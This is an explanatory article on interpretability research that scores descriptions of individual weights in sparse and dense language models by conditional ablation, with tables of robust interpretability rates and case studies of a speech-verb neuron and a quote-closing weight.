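Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.3400 and removing a weight raises it to 2.3410, so ΔCE is 0.0010. The weight's description is "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". If switching the weight on only at these tokens gives a loss of 2.3401, recovery is 1 − 0.0001/0.0010 = 0.9. If switching it on only at the other tokens gives 2.3408, the inverse is 1 − 0.0008/0.0010 = 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.9) and 1 minus the inverse (0.8), which is 0.8. An actual weight in OpenAI's sparse model got this description, with a recovery of about 1 and an inverse of about 0.

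A weight counts as interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. Without the second condition, a description that is true for every token would get a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A description that picks 40% of tokens at random would score about 0.4.

The score still doesn't penalise a description for being somewhat too broad. If a weight matters only at "import", a description that covers "import" and a third of all other tokens could also score 1. The inverse doesn't detect this, because it measures only whether the description misses places where the weight matters.

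### How many weights passed?

The researchers applied the method to OpenAI's sparse model, to a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on the same stories, and to Pythia-70m, a small dense model. They tested each description on new text, first on one sample and then on ten more. The strictest measure, the "robust" rate, counts only descriptions whose average score over the ten samples is at least 0.75 and reliably better than chance.

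| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All figures are shares of the nonzero weights. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The robust rate is about six times higher in the sparse model.

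In the sparse models, 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across new samples of text, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m. The absolute rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

The gap may partly reflect how small the effects of individual weights are in dense models. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that changed the loss by at least 0.0001 were robustly interpretable. The weights sampled from the dense models included few or none with effects that large. A weight with a tiny effect could follow a simple pattern that the measurements are too noisy to reveal.

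### A speech-verb neuron from both sides

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also examined some neurons through both their activations and their weights. The most detailed case is neuron 2461 in layer 1 of Drori's sparse model. The neuron's value before the GeLU function averages −2.0. Its highest values, from 3.5 to 3.9, are on speech verbs such as "announced", "whispered" and "said", and its lowest, from −7.2 to −6.4, are mostly on "is" and "are". Someone who saw only these examples would label the neuron a speech-verb detector.

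The neuron has 86 nonzero input weights. The researchers studied the 20 with the strongest effects and sorted them into five groups by their descriptions:

| Group | Weights | Where they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the neuron on speech verbs | 6 | "said", "roared", "whispered", "called", "wondered", "shouted" |
| Lower it on mental verbs | 3 | "thought", "believed", "understood" |
| Lower it on modal verbs | 1 | "would", "could" |
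| Respond to punctuation | 7 | Commas and full stops between clauses |
| Respond to particular words or phrases | 3 | "as", "called out", verbs of physical action |

The two accounts are compatible. The activations show the combined effect of the neuron's inputs, and the weights show how the neuron distinguishes "said" from a similar verb such as "thought". Top-activating examples can't show this distinction because they don't include the verbs that don't activate the neuron.

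Some of the evidence for the groups is weak. The description of the modal-verb weight failed the test, with a recovery of only 0.27 and an inverse of 0.73. The other 66 weights had effects too small to measure. The researchers suggest that the punctuation weights explain much of the strong negative response to "is" and "are", because these words often come soon after a comma or full stop. But an input weight reads only the stream at the current token, so earlier attention would have to carry the information about punctuation forward.

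The strongest negative values also matter less than they seem to. GeLU turns −2 into about −0.05 and −7 into almost exactly 0, so lowering the input from −2 to −7 hardly changes the neuron's output. The negative weights matter most where they cancel a positive input that would otherwise activate the neuron. One could test this by removing the three mental-verb weights and checking whether the neuron then activates on "thought".

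In OpenAI's sparse model, a neuron that activates mainly on numbers showed a similar split. It has only nine nonzero input weights, and some matter for one-digit numbers, some for two-digit numbers and some for three-digit numbers.

### The quote-closing weight

A weight can also fail the test because the descriptions are too limited. One weight in OpenAI's sparse model keeps the model from closing a string too early. The best description of it scored −0.98 when descriptions could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when they could also refer to the eight previous tokens. Scores can be negative because a weight may help in some places and do harm in others, and a bad description can switch it on mostly where it does harm.

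The current token isn't enough to determine whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string, because that depends on what came before. Descriptions that also use the previous few tokens still can't easily express meaning, such as whether a word refers to a person, or track something over a long passage. Some weights that failed may therefore have a simple role that a short Python function can't describe.

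The method combines the two approaches, because it studies weights but describes them using the texts where they matter most. As with top-activating examples, a description could fail on other kinds of text, since the new samples came from the same kind of text as the original. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that their descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. For the speech-verb neuron, they studied only input weights, which leaves open what the neuron writes after "said".

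### Do the results carry over to dense models?

The robust rates of 1.5% and 0.4% suggest that single weights are the wrong unit for most dense models. Researchers could build sparse models instead, but Gao and colleagues estimate that these need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described it as challenging to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

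Removing weights after training doesn't seem to make a model's circuits simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) zeroed up to 90% of the weights in a trained image model, and the circuits for recognising particular classes didn't involve fewer units.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. This suggests that the two models represent some things similarly, but the researchers had trained the sparse model to match the dense one, so separately trained models might not match.

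In dense models, whole neurons look more promising than single weights. Arora and colleagues built small circuits from neurons, and the core neurons in the true-or-false task had large effects. The formulas for conditional ablation don't require the removed part to be a single weight, so researchers could apply them to a neuron whose removal measurably changes the loss.

Researchers could remove the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B everywhere, then restore it only after words like "once", where it makes "again" more likely. In a separate run, they could restore it only at the ends of sentences, where it makes "again" less likely. Comparing how well each run recovers the model's original predictions would show which role matters more to them.
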